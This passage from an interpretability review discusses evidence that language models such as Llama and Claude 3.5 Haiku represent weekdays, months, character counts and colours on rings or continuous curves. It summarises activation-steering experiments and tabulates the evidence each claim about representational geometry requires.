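The sensitivity pattern partly reflects the words the model can output. Steering around the ring changes the logits of the weekday names even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues excluded 14 weekday tokens from the output and repeated the measurement. The overall response was much smaller but still rose and fell seven times around the ring. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern, so weekday names strengthen it but aren't its only cause.

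Gupta and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know what causes low sensitivity or how reliably it identifies normal activations. They also acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days might depend on the curve they fitted, because another curve would pass through different points.

A researcher could test the method on a quantity with many values, such as character count, by fitting a curve through every twentieth count and measuring the sensitivity at the counts in between. If sensitivity rose there too, even though the model often produces those activations, the seven low points for weekdays would be little evidence that the weekday ring is discrete.

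Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete concept, since there are only seven of them. English has no common name for a point between Monday and Tuesday, so a model gains little by learning to represent one. The clock-time and natural-text tests make a continuous weekday ring unlikely in Llama, but this conclusion doesn't extend to colour or temperature.

### Adding months in base 10

A model could still calculate with seven separate states, so whether it uses them needs its own test. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where and how Llama-3.1-8B does its base-10 addition for days, months and hours. For each quantity, such as the input month, this method finds a small subspace of the residual stream in which swapping activations between two prompts has the effect the researchers predict.

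Interventions on the activations place the addition in the MLP at layer 18. Just before that MLP, changing the input month or the number of months to add worked in over 95% of cases. Just after it, changing the input month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while intervening on the subspace for the answer now worked almost perfectly.

The next test distinguishes ordinary addition from rotation around a circle of months. On a 12-month circle, 9 and 21 are the same position, because both correspond to September. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions and inserted them into sums such as "6+8=". Activations from questions totaling 9 and from questions totaling 21 made the model output different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month at the layer where the activations were taken.

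This intervention produced the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high also count. For questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", it recovered the correct total in 63% of cases, so the model had often done the sum correctly but failed to convert it to a month.

The addition involves circles other than the circle of months. Llama represents numbers with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on ordinary sums, then used the probes to steer the answers to questions about days, months and hours. They had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests other information also affects the answer.

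About 0.2% of the neurons in the MLP, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

Two of these neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Without them, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. This suggests another reason the outputs studied by Wurgaft and colleagues form a loop. If addition is slightly imprecise, its errors will tend to fall on nearby days, whether or not the model uses a ring of weekdays.

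The results of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this, because their intervention changed the day at its own token, in early layers, before the addition. Changing Monday to Friday at that point should change the answer whether the model then rotates around a ring or converts Friday to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that move forwards in time. They also didn't work out how the model converts the total back to a day or month, a step that could still use the ring.

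### A curve that the model compares with another

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku give better evidence that a model uses a curve. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count and then traced how the model compares it with the width of a line.

They first removed the subspace that contains the curve at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but not otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

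They then changed the model's representation of the character count in a passage with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line had 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", wouldn't fit. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Doing this in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

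Like the weekday interventions by Engels and colleagues, these interventions alone would show only that the subspace contains the count. The evidence that the curve's shape matters comes from the attention heads. The model represents the line width on a second curve, and certain heads transform both curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

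Before this transformation, the cosine similarity between matching directions on the two curves was at most about 0.25. In the space the head uses for comparison, it was close to 1 for counts and widths that differed by the right amount. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these similarities from the head's weights and from linear probes, so they don't depend on how the curves look in a PCA plot.

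One comparison works for many line widths because the counts lie in order along a curve. If they lay on a single straight line, the head couldn't rotate one set of positions to match the other. Several heads use different offsets, which lets the model estimate the remaining space more precisely. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the other heads' outputs distinguish the two cases.

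The evidence for continuity is also better than for weekdays, although character counts are whole numbers. Linear probes misjudged the count by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming separate clusters. However, the interventions used averages for counts that occur in text, so they don't show how the model would respond to a position between 42 and 43.

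### Quantities with values in between

Some concepts do have intermediate values. Bhalla and colleagues steered between class means for colour and temperature and found that the model's colour names and temperature descriptions changed smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how Llama-3.2 infers the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution from a list of samples. It reports that these estimates lie on curved manifolds and that steering in a straight line changes several properties of the estimate together.

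Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so the network's normal activations cover the positions between any two points. When the researchers steered the activations along the fitted curve, the predicted car moved smoothly uphill. When they steered along a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

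The predicted images are the useful evidence here. The 0.99 correlation between distances in activations and behaviour is not independent evidence, because the researchers calculated the probability of each position from the activation's distance to a set of average activations, not from the predicted images.

### What evidence does each claim need?

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the evidence rules out |
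|---|---|---|
| The values form a ring or curve | Distances in the full activation space follow the expected order, using prompts that each contain one value | A shape created by projection or by mixing neighbours |
| The curve is continuous | Natural inputs with intermediate values lie between the others, and early steering to those positions produces the corresponding outputs | A smooth line drawn between separate states |
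| The model uses information on the curve | Changing the position changes the output as predicted, while an equally large change elsewhere doesn't | Information that is present but has no effect |
| The model uses the shape to compute | A later component depends on the order or angle of the points, and a scrambled arrangement stops it from working | A set of distinct labels that happens to form a curve |

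For colour, a researcher could fit the curve to half of the hues and predict where the rest should fall. They could then steer an early layer to each predicted position and check, on each prompt, whether the model names the corresponding hue. If it does, the curve predicts hues it wasn't fitted to.
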